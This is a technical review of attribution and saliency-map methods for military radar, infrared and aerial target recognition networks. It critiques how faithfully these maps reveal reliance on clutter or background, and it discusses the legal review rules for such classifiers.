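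The nine methods were deconvolution, plain gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, feature ablation, occlusion, GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP. Bauer and colleagues analysed 400 images, with 54 maps for each. They used their software's default settings, so better settings might remove some of the disagreement they found.

Most of the maps shown are brightest near the vehicle. Occlusion gave clean maps and deconvolution gave noisy ones, and the larger networks tended to have cleaner maps. For VGG16, the largest network, all nine methods highlighted the same dot at the tip of the M35 cargo truck. The dot could be a part of the truck that VGG16 depends on, or just a strong reflection that attracts high attribution scores. Covering the dot and recording the class score would distinguish the two.

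The faithfulness scores depended on the combination of network and method. With most methods, the maps of MNASNet, a small network, scored lower than those of the other networks, but they did much better with input times gradient. Deconvolution seemed to produce faithful maps only for the two EfficientNets, while feature ablation seemed to do so for all six networks.

Feature ablation has an advantage on this measure because both replace pixels. Klotz and colleagues also found that faithfulness measures have the same problems as methods that alter the image. Plain gradients scored low on faithfulness for every network but well on sparseness, so a reviewer who wanted sparse, readable maps would have chosen one of the less faithful methods.

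Bauer and colleagues also used a class-swap measure, which computes the structural similarity between the map for the correct class and the map for a randomly chosen class. A low value is supposed to be good, because a map should depend on the class it explains. But suppose a network separates only the T72 from the T62, and one class score is always the negative of the other. The gradients for the two classes then differ only in sign. Plain gradient maps drop the sign, so the two maps are identical and get the worst possible value, even though both correctly show which pixels affect the decision.

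### Does VGG16 use the target more than MNASNet does?

To compare networks, Bauer and colleagues measured how strongly the maps emphasised the target and the shadow. The target scored higher than the shadow on all three measures for VGG16, but the difference was less clear for MNASNet. They concluded that VGG16 relies more heavily on the target.

Bauer and colleagues warn that black baselines are biased against shadows, but this bias affects both networks, so it doesn't by itself explain the difference between them. MNASNet's maps were also less faithful with most methods. This is a more serious problem, because the network's weaker preference for the target could come from poor maps rather than from different behaviour.

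The comparison also left out the clutter. A map that scores low on the target might have its high values on the shadow, on the grass or scattered at random, and measuring only the target and shadow can't distinguish the last two. Hiding each of the three regions and recording how much accuracy each network loses would test the conclusion better.

Even the localisation measures disagreed. VGG16's maps had almost perfect AUC for the target, where AUC is the chance that a random pixel inside the region scores higher than one outside it. They generally did less well on normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), the average score inside the region, measured in standard deviations above the map's mean.

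Two attribution maps can have the same AUC but very different NSS. For a target covering 1,000 of the 16,384 pixels in a crop, a map that highlights the whole target evenly and nothing else has an AUC of 1 and an NSS of 3.9. If one target pixel instead has nearly all the score and the others are barely above the background, AUC is still 1 but NSS falls to about 0.12. Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures, and found no attribution method that was best for every network.

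### Self-Matching CAM multiplies the map by the image

Other researchers have changed Grad-CAM to suit radar. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Matching CAM*, observed that existing class activation methods either covered only part of an MSTAR vehicle or spilled over its edges. Their method brings each feature map Aₖ and the radar image I to a common size, rescales them and multiplies them cell by cell. It then adds up the products with the weights αₖ of an existing method:

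L = Σₖ αₖ(Aₖ ∘ I)

where ∘ means multiplication cell by cell. The image is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

L = I ∘ Σₖ αₖAₖ

Self-Matching CAM is therefore essentially an ordinary class activation map multiplied by the brightness of the image. Here is what this does to a network that responds more to clutter and shadow than to the vehicle:

| Region | Brightness | Ordinary map | Self-Matching CAM |
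|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Clutter | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Shadow | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The ordinary map gives the clutter twice the vehicle's score, but multiplying the map by the radar image reduces the clutter's score to less than a quarter of the vehicle's. If the ordinary map were the same everywhere, the result would be a copy of the radar image. A sharp outline of the vehicle therefore comes partly from the multiplication and can't by itself show what the network uses.

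Feng and colleagues also ran two tests that do use the network's outputs. They trained AlexNet to 98.5% accuracy on MSTAR, marked the pixels with a map value of at least 0.8 of the maximum, and blacked out either those pixels or all the others. The comparison included several relatives of Grad-CAM that weight the feature maps differently:

| Method | Confidence lost when the marked pixels are hidden | Confidence lost when only the marked pixels remain |
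|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 96.5% | 64.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 47.6% | 41.7% |
| XGrad-CAM | 96.3% | 57.6% |
| Ablation-CAM | 49.2% | 58.1% |
| Score-CAM | 99.8% | 61.3% |
| Self-Matching CAM | 96.8% | 0.2% |

The first column shows that the marked pixels matter, but a network that depends on both the vehicle and the ground would also fail without the vehicle. The second column tests whether the network depends on clutter. If AlexNet really kept 99.8% of its confidence with all unmarked pixels black, it could recognise these vehicles without the clutter.

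Another experiment in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this figure. Feng and colleagues report that the original AlexNet could not classify images that showed only the marked pixels, whichever method had marked them. A network that had lost only 0.2% of its confidence should have classified nearly all of these images correctly.

They suggest that the original network had learned "coincident" information unrelated to the target, much as a program might tell men from women by the colour of their clothes. If so, the network relied on something outside the marked pixels, and a map confined to the vehicle misrepresented how the network made its decision. The unnatural black surroundings could also have caused the failure.

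A second AlexNet, trained on images masked with Self-Matching CAM, scored more than 95% on both masked and original images. The marked pixels therefore contain enough information to identify the vehicles, which is unsurprising because networks trained only on the vehicle also do well. The first AlexNet may still have used other pixels.

Feng and colleagues chose not to compare their maps with edge detectors or programs that locate targets, because these don't use the network's feature maps. That difference is a good reason to include them, because if a simple outline of the vehicle did as well in the masking tests, the success of Self-Matching CAM would depend little on the information it takes from the network.

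### SCC-CAM adds noise until the answer changes

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping*, developed SCC-CAM, which changes the weights instead of multiplying by the image. It works in four steps:

1. Add noise that resembles radar clutter to the whole image.
2. Increase the noise until the network changes its answer.
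3. For each feature map, calculate the fraction of its activation that the noise removed.
4. Rescale these fractions to between 0 and 1, and use them to weight the feature maps.

The idea is that features whose activations fall sharply as the prediction changes were supporting the original prediction. But the weights measure only the change in activation, so a feature map that is very sensitive to noise could get a high weight even if it hardly affects the class score.

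The noise follows a Rayleigh distribution, a common model of radar clutter. Cui and colleagues argue that adding it to Rayleigh clutter leaves the type of distribution unchanged, but this isn't strictly true. The mean of a Rayleigh distribution is 1.91 times its standard deviation, while the ratio is 2.71 for the sum of two independent Rayleigh variables with the same scale. The noise also brightens the ground and fills in the shadow, so it disturbs all three regions.

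The strength of the noise affects how much clutter the map shows. In one example with VGG16, the highlights on the background weakened and the map concentrated on the vehicle as the noise approached the level that changed the network's prediction. A reader who saw only the final map would miss the earlier background highlights.

Cui and colleagues tested SCC-CAM on MSTAR with three networks. When they kept only the highlighted area of each image, confidence fell by an average of 42 to 57%, compared with 43 to 59% for Score-CAM and 46 to 61% for Grad-CAM++. SCC-CAM had the smallest drop each time, but it beat Score-CAM by only one to three percentage points, and confidence still fell by around half.

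Since a larger area makes this test easier, they also multiplied each loss by the share of the image that the map highlighted. This correction favors small maps too much. If a map highlighted only one useless pixel of a 128 by 128 crop, the classifier might lose all its confidence, but the map would score 100% × 1/16,384, or about 0.006%, far better than any real map in the study.

Their retraining test avoids that problem. They trained each network again on images that showed only the highlighted areas, and tested it on the original test set:

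| Network | Trained on whole images | Grad-CAM++ areas only | Score-CAM areas only | SCC-CAM areas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 95.6% | 71.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| ResNet18 | 96.3% | 70.3% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Small ten-layer network | 98.3% | 78.9% | 80.1% | 81.2% |

SCC-CAM's areas contain slightly more usable information than the others, although some of the loss in accuracy may come from training on masked images and testing on whole ones. But a network can learn from areas that the original network ignored. Shaya's network scored 73% using only a 16-pixel-wide frame of clutter, so accuracies of 76 to 81% are weak evidence that a map has found the decisive part of an MSTAR image.

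Cui and colleagues write that they also trained networks on the areas outside the highlights, but their table covers only the highlighted areas. The missing results would be more useful than the reported ones for judging reliance on clutter. High accuracy outside the highlights would show that the maps left out information a network could use, and a swap test could then establish whether the original network used it.

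### When a neat outline counts as success

*A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MS-CAM, a successor to *Self-Matching CAM*. MS-CAM keeps the multiplication by the image and adds a weight for each position in each feature map. This weight is the gradient of the class score at that position, with negative values set to zero, so an active feature counts only where strengthening it would raise the class score.

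A study of MS-CAM tested it on satellite radar images of three classes of ship and one of aircraft, with 1,000 images per class. In a visual comparison of six methods on 14 images, MS-CAM was preferred because it covered the objects almost completely and showed less background noise. Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the background, which the study attributes to the way radar forms images.

The network may instead have used the background. Ships are usually surrounded by water and parked aircraft by tarmac, so the background could help the network tell them apart. If it did, a faithful map would highlight the background, and a method that removed those highlights would make the map less faithful.

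Choosing an attribution method by how neatly its maps cover the target is circular. Researchers assume that the network relies on the target itself, then treat the resulting maps as evidence that it does. Multiplying the map by a radar image in which the target is the brightest object builds in the same assumption.

Highlights on the background can also be unfaithful, since they can come from coarse cells or noise. A background swap could test this on Cui and colleagues' networks. SCC-CAM's highlights were mostly on the vehicle for VGG16, but also covered the shadow and surrounding background for ResNet18. If ResNet18 lost more accuracy than VGG16 in the swap, its wider highlights would probably be faithful. If both lost the same amount, the difference between the maps would need another explanation.

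Researchers can also avoid this circularity by fixing the correct answer in advance. Ye and colleagues knew where they had added reflectors to a vehicle, so they could count how many their maps highlighted. For clutter, a researcher could paste vehicles onto random MSTAR backgrounds and train a network to name the class of the vehicle that originally appeared in each background. The pasted vehicle would be useless for this task, so an attribution method that still outlined it would be unsuitable for finding reliance on clutter.

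Neat outlines are useful for locating objects. Sun and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted areas. In their main example, a threshold of 45% of the map's maximum gave good boxes, while 30% included too much background. The best threshold varied between images. Neat coverage is a fair test for this task because the correct answer is the position of the ship or aircraft.

### Human ratings and fidelity scores

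Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold-Based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, judged maps partly by asking people. Their method tries to avoid the unnatural images that arise when ordinary Shapley calculations hide pixels independently. A generator learns to produce realistic radar images from a short list of numbers, and a second network converts each real image into such a list. The method calculates a Shapley value for each number, then distributes it over the pixels according to how much that number changes them:

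pixel score ∝ Σₚ (∂Iᵢ/∂Uₚ) × φₚ

where Iᵢ is a pixel's brightness, Uₚ is a number in the list and φₚ is its Shapley value. The final map, called Fusion-SHAP, is a weighted average of this map and an ordinary Shapley map.

Hu and colleagues compared it with six other methods on MSTAR. People rated the validity of the explanations from 1 to 10. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the output change that a map predicts for an altered image and the change that actually occurs. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly. Lower values are better for both:

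| Method | Human rating | Infidelity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.15 | 0.0423 | 269.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.0000035 | 2.41 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 5.10 | 0.0552 | 48.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.90 | 0.0697 | 3.44 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.15 | 0.0079 | 4.02 |
| Ordinary Shapley | 5.70 | 0.0009 | 3.42 |
| Fusion-SHAP | 5.95 | 0.000071 | 2.13 |

The paper reports that Fusion-SHAP did best on all three measures, but its own table gives Grad-CAM an infidelity about 20 times lower. Grad-CAM therefore predicted the network's output best by this measure, although people gave it the lowest possible rating.

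Grad-CAM's low infidelity doesn't make it the most faithful method, because infidelity depends on the scale of the map and the size of the alterations. If the alterations change the output by only 0.002, a blank map has an infidelity of 0.002², or 0.000004, close to Grad-CAM's value. Doubling every score in a map also doubles its sensitivity. The ranking would be more informative if the comparison included a blank map and put all the maps on a common scale.

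Human ratings are an even weaker guide for radar than for photographs. Feng, Ji and colleagues, in *Analytical Interpretation of the Gap of CNN's Cognition between SAR and Optical*, showed 20 people partly hidden images and asked how confident they were that each contained a specific object. People needed to see more of a radar image than of a photograph to become confident. The paper also suggests that radar targets usually have a simple background, whereas a photograph's background can help a network identify the object. Raters who assumed this about MSTAR images would give low marks to a map that correctly showed reliance on clutter.

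## Infrared and electro-optical target recognition

Most of the radar networks described so far classify a crop that contains one vehicle. Infrared and electro-optical systems usually have to find the vehicle in a larger scene first, so researchers who make maps for these sensors mostly explain detectors, which need a separate map for each box they draw.

### Making a map for one box

An attribution method needs a single number to explain. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, get one by checking whether a detector still finds the same box when parts of the image are missing. Their method, D-RISE, has four steps:

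1. Choose the box to explain.
2. Multiply the image by thousands of random masks, each of which blacks out about half of it in soft-edged patches.
3. Run the detector on each masked image and find the candidate box most similar to the chosen one.
4. Add up the masks, weighting each by that similarity.

The similarity between the chosen box and a candidate is

s = IoU × cos(P, P′) × O′

IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. P and P′ are their lists of class probabilities, compared by cosine similarity, and O′ is the detector's confidence that the candidate contains an object. A candidate with an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 has an overall similarity of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. If a mask shifts the box so that the IoU drops to 0.3, the overall similarity falls to 0.24 even though the class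 hasn't changed. The map therefore reflects evidence for the box's position as well as its label.

D-RISE uses only the detector's outputs, so a reviewer can run it without access to the detector's internals. It can also explain a missed object, because the user can specify a box where the detector found nothing. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image on one detector and 170 on another. When Petsiuk and colleagues scrambled the detector's weights, the saliency maps became unintelligible.

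They then planted a spurious feature in the training images, a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box. When they moved the dot onto empty background, the detector could report a hydrant there, and the map highlighted the dot. The map succeeded, but this was an easy test because the dot is as small and sharp as the hospital tag in the X-ray experiments.

Black masks may bias saliency maps for infrared images. If hot objects appear bright, a black patch looks like something very cold, so hiding a hot engine changes the image far more than hiding cool grass. The map may favour the engine for that reason.

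### Grids, small vehicles and Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is much faster than D-RISE but doesn't transfer easily to detectors. In *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery*, a student project with the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Ben Hassine (2025) explains why for YOLOv11, one of a popular family of fast detectors. For a 640-by-640-pixel image, YOLOv11 uses three grids: 80 by 80 cells for small objects, 40 by 40 for medium ones and 20 by 20 for large ones. Each cell proposes a box, giving 8,400 candidates. The software then drops candidates that have low confidence or overlap a better one.

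Gradients can't pass through the final step that filters a detector's candidate boxes. The user therefore has to pick a candidate from before that step and explain its confidence score. The saliency map has to come from the layer that produced the candidate, because a map from the wrong grid wouldn't explain the box.

Even with the right grid, Grad-CAM's averaging can highlight objects other than the one being explained. One cell produces the confidence of one box, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere else. Suppose it is 1 in a single cell of the 80 by 80 grid. Grad-CAM averages it to 1/6,400 and applies that weight to the whole feature map. If the feature map responds to ten tanks, the explanation for one tank highlights all ten. Petsiuk and colleagues found that Grad-CAM on an older YOLO detector highlighted every object of a similar category. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradient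 and activation cell by cell without averaging, highlights too little on YOLOv11, leaving only a small blob near the middle of the box.

Perturbation methods also have difficulty with small objects. D-RISE's usual masks have 16 by 16 patches, so each patch is 40 pixels wide on a 640-pixel image. The aerial photographs in the DLR project have a resolution of 5 to 45 cm per pixel. At 45 cm per pixel, each patch is 18 metres wide, enough to cover a car, its shadow and a good deal of road, so the saliency map can't show which of them affected the detection.

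Smaller patches require more network runs. Sliding a 16-pixel patch over an image 8,192 pixels wide in 16-pixel steps takes more than 262,000 runs. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, reduce this number by hiding large squares first and subdividing only those whose removal changes the output. They acknowledge that this can miss redundant evidence, such as when either the vehicle or the ground alone is enough to produce the answer.

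### Roofs, shadows and a hidden building

Ben Hassine trained YOLOv11 on EAGLE, a DLR dataset of 748 aerial images with 215,986 vehicles. The labels distinguish only small vehicles from large ones, so the task tests detection more than classification. The detector's mean average precision, which reflects both missed vehicles and false alarms, was 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. A predicted box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.5.

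To repair HiResCAM, the project traces each contributing cell back to the image. It computes how strongly every pixel affects the cell's activations, blurs the result and multiplies it by the cell's importance. The faithfulness score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve:

| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced HiResCAM | 0.868 | 0.857 | 0.589 |
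| D-RISE | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.393 |
| D-CLOSE (hides superpixels of several sizes) | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.595 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.066 |
| HiResCAM | −0.174 | 0.362 | 0.040 |

The project's table misplaces some of the differences for the second image, so the values above come from its insertion and deletion areas. The new method's range of 0.589 to 0.868 comes from only these three images, far too few to rank it against D-RISE.

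The design also has a weakness when only one cell contributes to a box, because that cell's importance is then a constant that multiplies the whole map. The shape of the map shows everything the cell responds to, whether or not the response raised the confidence. The map could still score well, because the pixels that affect the cell are mostly on and around the vehicle. A simple control would be a map that is bright at the centre of the box and fades outwards. Danese and colleagues included a centre-weighted map of the whole image in their comparison, and on one set of industrial photographs it located defects slightly better than LIME did.

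The EAGLE maps mostly highlighted roofs, windows and shadows. False alarms tended to involve white objects and truck-like shadows. For some missed cars, D-RISE indicated that a nearby building had lowered the confidence. After Ben Hassine blacked out one such building, the detector found the car with a confidence of 0.51, above the cut-off of 0.25.

This direct test is stronger evidence than the map alone. But a black patch beside a car looks rather like a shadow, and the maps suggest that the detector uses shadows as evidence of vehicles. Replacing the building with road or grass in many images would show whether the result came from removing the building or from adding a patch that resembles a shadow.

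### Visible light and three infrared bands

Bayer, Münch and Arens (2021), at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, compared three saliency methods in *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data*. The images show driving scenes at a university by day and night, in visible light and in near, mid-wave and far infrared. The team trained a separate EfficientDet-D0 detector for each band, and another on visible and mid-wave infrared images together.

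Besides Grad-CAM, they used RISE, the forerunner of D-RISE, and SIDU, which uses the network's own feature maps as masks. Each cell gives the insertion area, where higher is better, and then the deletion area, where lower is better:

| Training images | Grad-CAM | RISE | SIDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.30 / 0.22 | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.11 |
| Near infrared | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.34 / 0.12 | 0.38 / 0.10 |
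| Mid-wave infrared | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.54 / 0.15 | 0.58 / 0.13 |
| Far infrared | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.17 | 0.61 / 0.15 |
| Visible and mid-wave | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.25 | 0.67 / 0.20 |

Both areas grow with the detector's confidence, so they don't show that maps are more faithful in far infrared than in visible light. If a detector were twice as confident on every altered image, both areas would double while the maps stayed the same. The table is better for comparing methods within a row, where Grad-CAM does worst. One likely reason is that discarding negative values left many of its maps empty or nearly empty.

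SIDU scored best, but Bayer and colleagues thought its maps seemed to focus on random areas, and they found RISE's maps the most obvious. SIDU can't produce a map for a chosen class, which may explain why its focus seemed random. The detector may also have used some of those areas. Looking at the maps can't show whether it did, and the same is true of the radar maps that covered more than the vehicle.

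The maps became more focused after training on both kinds of image, but RISE's score did not improve. Its insertion area minus its deletion area was 0.39 for both the mid-wave detector and the combined one. EfficientDet-D0 was also the detector that did best in the randomisation tests by Padmanabhan and colleagues, although they used other attribution methods.

### Maps that guided changes to synthetic training images

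In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) applied saliency maps to military vehicle detection. They used night-time mid-wave infrared video of eight vehicle types from the DSIAC dataset, at distances of 1,000 to 2,000 m. The real training images showed vehicles roughly from the front or rear, while the test images showed them from the side. To supply the missing side views, they added synthetic images rendered in a game engine.

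For a pair of classes that the detector confused, the team averaged SHAP maps over the correctly recognised images of each class and, separately, over the confused images. The team classed areas that mattered for both the mistake and the wrong class as common features, and areas that mattered only for the right class as unique features. A person then edited the 3D model to strengthen a unique feature or weaken a common one.

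In one case the detector took the SUV for a BTR70 armoured carrier 57 times. The team blamed the SUV's warm bonnet, which resembled the BTR70's hot exhaust, and made the rest of the synthetic SUV more realistic. The mistakes fell to 24. In the other case they darkened the hot engine panel of the synthetic ZSU-23/4, which made it less realistic. The mean average precision for three sizes of YOLOv8 was:

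| Training images | Nano | Small | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 90.0% | – | – |
| Real and synthetic | 94.6% | 95.6% | 89.6% |
| SUV edited | 95.7% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| ZSU-23/4 edited | 95.7% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| Both edited | 96.1% | 96.4% | 90.7% |

The controls address several other explanations. The scores are averages over repeated training runs. Replacing half of the real images with synthetic ones also helped, so the first gain didn't come just from having more images. Two training methods that concentrate on difficult examples scored 94.5% and 94.4%, slightly below training on the unedited synthetic data.

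None of this shows that the maps were faithful. There was no control in which a person saw the same list of mistakes and the same images without the maps. That person might well have noticed that both vehicles have a bright spot in a similar place. Making the synthetic SUV more realistic could also improve the detector regardless of which features it had been using.

The maps were also open to interpretation. The main text attributes the SUV mistakes to the bonnet and the exhaust, while the supplement points to an area near the wheel arch. The supplement also counts the test-set mistakes by viewing angle. If those counts guided the edits, part of the 1.5-point gain may not carry over to new images. The team could test the bonnet explanation directly by darkening the bonnet in the real SUV images and checking whether the detector stops classifying them as "BTR70".

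### Heat and background in the infrared data

The DSIAC mistakes show that heat from an engine or exhaust can mislead an infrared network. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) also lists tracks and sun-warmed parts as useful cues, but warns that coatings or heat management can alter these cues. Mital and colleagues excluded daytime images because sunlight would have complicated the rendering, so their results don't show how the detector handles a sun-warmed hull.

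Another concern is how the DSIAC data were collected. The cameras didn't move, the backgrounds are similar, and successive frames are almost identical, yet earlier studies often trained on every tenth frame and tested on the neighbouring frames. Shaya avoids re-splitting radar images at random because neighbouring viewing angles of one vehicle are also near-duplicates.

Splitting the data by viewing angle keeps near-duplicate views of the vehicle out of the test set, but not near-duplicate backgrounds. Because the vehicles drove in circles, one video can supply front views for training and side views for testing against the same background. The attribution maps give some reason to worry that networks rely on that background. For the detector trained only on real images, on average only 39% of the positive SHAP values lay inside the vehicle's box, compared with 54% when training included synthetic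 images. But these studies don't show that any network identified a vehicle by its background or the time of day.

### Video fused with radio signals

A system with two sensors also raises the question of which one it relies on. Vakil, Blasch and colleagues studied this in *Visualizations of Fusion of Electro Optical (EO) and Passive Radio-Frequency (PRF) Data* using ESCAPE, a US Air Force dataset in which similar vehicles swap places inside a garage to deceive a tracker. The video shows only what is outside the garage, but a passive radio receiver, which transmits nothing itself, picks up additional clues.

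Researchers drew a histogram of the radio data over each video frame, trained a network on the combined images, and sorted the network's maps by hand into those that focused on the video, the radio data, or both. Video-focused maps dominated when the vehicle was in view. Maps that focused on both were common when the vehicle was hidden and a similar one was visible.

That pattern makes sense, but the team expected it and admits that the sorting is subjective. The histogram also overlaps the video, so one highlighted pixel can belong to both. The network's accuracy is a little unclear too. The abstract gives an F1 score of 0.9 (a measure that balances false alarms against misses), but the discussion mentions results in the low to mid 0.8s.

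Maps for a network that received only radio data were blank. Vakil and colleagues attributed this to guessing, since the network's F1 score was often below 0.5. Their earlier experiments are better evidence that the radio data helps, because neither sensor alone scored above 0.9 and the two together reached 0.95. But results from separate networks show only what information is available, as with radar networks trained on clutter alone. Pairing each video frame with radio data from another moment would show whether the combined network uses the radio data.

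### When context is legitimate

Petsiuk and colleagues' maps of kitchen scenes showed that a detector used the tap to find the sink, although the tap lay outside the sink's box. Few people would call that a fault. Adebayo and colleagues' definition of a spurious signal, one with no meaningful connection to how the data arise, settles easy cases like this one and the blue dot. It is less help with cues that have a real connection which can nevertheless fail:

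| Cue | Why it predicts the object | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow beside a car | The car casts it | Under an overcast sky |
| Road around a car | Drivers use roads | When the car is off the road |
| Hot engine panel | The engine's position is part of the design | When the engine is cold |
| Blue dot | The experimenters put it there | In any ordinary image |

For the middle cases, it seems more useful to ask whether the link between cue and target will hold where the system is used. A traffic counter can reasonably rely on roads to detect cars. The same reliance is a weakness in a military detector, since an opponent may park under trees to exploit detectors' poor performance there. An attribution map can show that the road matters, but not where the enemy will park. Testing on images without the cue would measure how much performance depends on it.

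### Written justifications are a different kind of evidence

Multimodal language models can answer questions about an infrared image and explain their answers in words. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) tested 11 of these models on 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 infrared images. Two language models judged whether each explanation named specific evidence, used heat where the question required it, and avoided misusing visible-light cues such as colour. Their joint verdicts agreed well with human ratings in a small check of 48 items.

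On average, the explanations for 36.9% of correct answers failed this test. Of the failed explanations, 72% were not grounded in heat and 46% used a visible-light cue. The failure rate ranged from about 4% for GPT-5.5 to 88% for the smallest models, and was highest for questions that a person could answer from the general layout of the scene.

These figures describe the models' written explanations, which may not reflect what determined their answers. A model could identify a vehicle by its hot engine but cite its colour in the explanation, or the reverse. An attribution map is at least calculated from the network or its outputs, whereas a written explanation is itself an output.

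In one experiment, Huang and colleagues froze the answers of four models and had the explanations rewritten until they cited better thermal evidence. The share of correct answers with acceptable explanations rose from 87.5% to 93.9%. Because the answers were already fixed, the rewritten explanations can't be evidence that the models used thermal information to reach those answers.

Changing the input is more informative. When the team replaced each infrared image with an artificial visible-light version, average accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 70.0%. Most questions evidently didn't require the original infrared image, although the artificial version still carried information from it. The explanations also mentioned heat less, as they ought to when the model has seen only a visible-style picture, but the team counts this as an erosion of grounding.

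### How this compares with radar

Researchers using MSTAR hid the vehicle, its shadow or the clutter across a whole test set, but none of these infrared or aerial studies ran a comparable test. The nearest equivalents are the blacked-out building, the moved blue dot and the single-sensor networks. Sielemann and colleagues randomised the surroundings in thousands of images, but these were visible-light images of traffic signs. A network can identify most MSTAR vehicles from the ground alone, but no one has shown the same for infrared targets or measured how much the infrared networks rely on the background, so the maps cannot be checked against such a measurement.

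The DSIAC data would allow such a test because it includes the position of every vehicle. The test could use Shaya's four inputs: the whole image, the background only, the target only, and the position of the mask without the image. The square over the vehicle would have to be the same size in every frame, since a vehicle's apparent size depends on its type and distance. If a network trained only on the background classified the vehicles well above chance, the DSIAC backgrounds would have the same problem as MSTAR's clutter. Pasting the vehicles onto backgrounds from other videos would then show whether a detector trained on whole images depends on the background.

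## Using attribution maps in the review of a target classifier

A reviewer has to approve or reject a classifier under legal and military rules, and those rules leave the choice of evidence largely open.

### What the rules require

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no method and does not mention explanations. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own rules also require legal reviews.

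The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), comes closest to an explainability rule. It requires appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), a defence analyst, notes that this clause was new in 2023 and links it to the opacity of deep learning. The directive requires that personnel be able to explain the technology but does not specify how. For example, an engineer who can report that a classifier loses 40 points of accuracy on unfamiliar ground has arguably explained more than one who supplies many heatmaps.

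The directive is much more detailed about testing. It requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and monitoring for changes in the environment that would require more tests. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, and need it again if their intended environment changes substantially. A classifier that only points out targets for an operator to select counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need this approval, but must still be tested.

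These requirements may have changed since. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directed an update of the procedures. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of revising them quickly, including shorter testing.

*Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), would have states carry out legal reviews, use tests to understand a weapon's limits, and provide understandable interfaces. It also lists measures against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, and against bias in datasets, which would cover a classifier's learned link between a vehicle and the grass around it. The draft does not use the word "explainable". Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that participants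 in January 2026 also regretted the absence of previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) counted 128 states and said the text was not yet public, so its wording may differ from the December draft. Neither Article 36, the 2023 directive nor the December draft requires attribution maps.

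*The Black Box, Unlocked* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, UNIDIR, 2020) distinguishes between predictability, or whether people can anticipate what a system will do, and understandability, or whether they can grasp how it works. Attribution maps are meant to help with understandability. Testing a classifier on new terrain helps assess its predictability, which matters more for deciding where a weapon may be used.

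### How far a map should change the reviewer's mind

A map can be treated like a medical test that sometimes misses a disease and sometimes finds one in a healthy patient. All the rates in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of classifiers are faulty, meaning that they rely on a spurious feature. Reviewers who look at the maps raise an alarm for 60% of the faulty classifiers and 40% of the sound ones. For 1,000 classifiers:

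| | Alarm | Clean map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Sound | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

The chance of a fault after an alarm is 180/460, or 39%. After a clean map it is 120/540, or 22%. In general, if p is the share of faulty classifiers, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate,

P(fault after an alarm) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)a]

P(fault after a clean map) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

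Neither result settles much. A reviewer who would not approve a classifier with a 30% chance of a fault will probably not approve one with a 22% chance, and 39% is a poor reason to reject one. Better error rates would change this:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance of a fault after an alarm | After a clean map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |
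| 95% | 40% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |

Reducing false alarms mainly makes an alarm more informative, and reducing misses mainly does the same for a clean map. The first row, where the map is useless, is the worst case in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

None of the radar studies measured these rates, and the trial with 200 participants recorded no alarms, only ratings of classifiers. Cardozo and colleagues' program for recognising the maps of faulty networks scored between 59% and 100% on the hardest images. The invented rates of 60% and 40% correspond to 60% accuracy, which is pessimistic but within that range.

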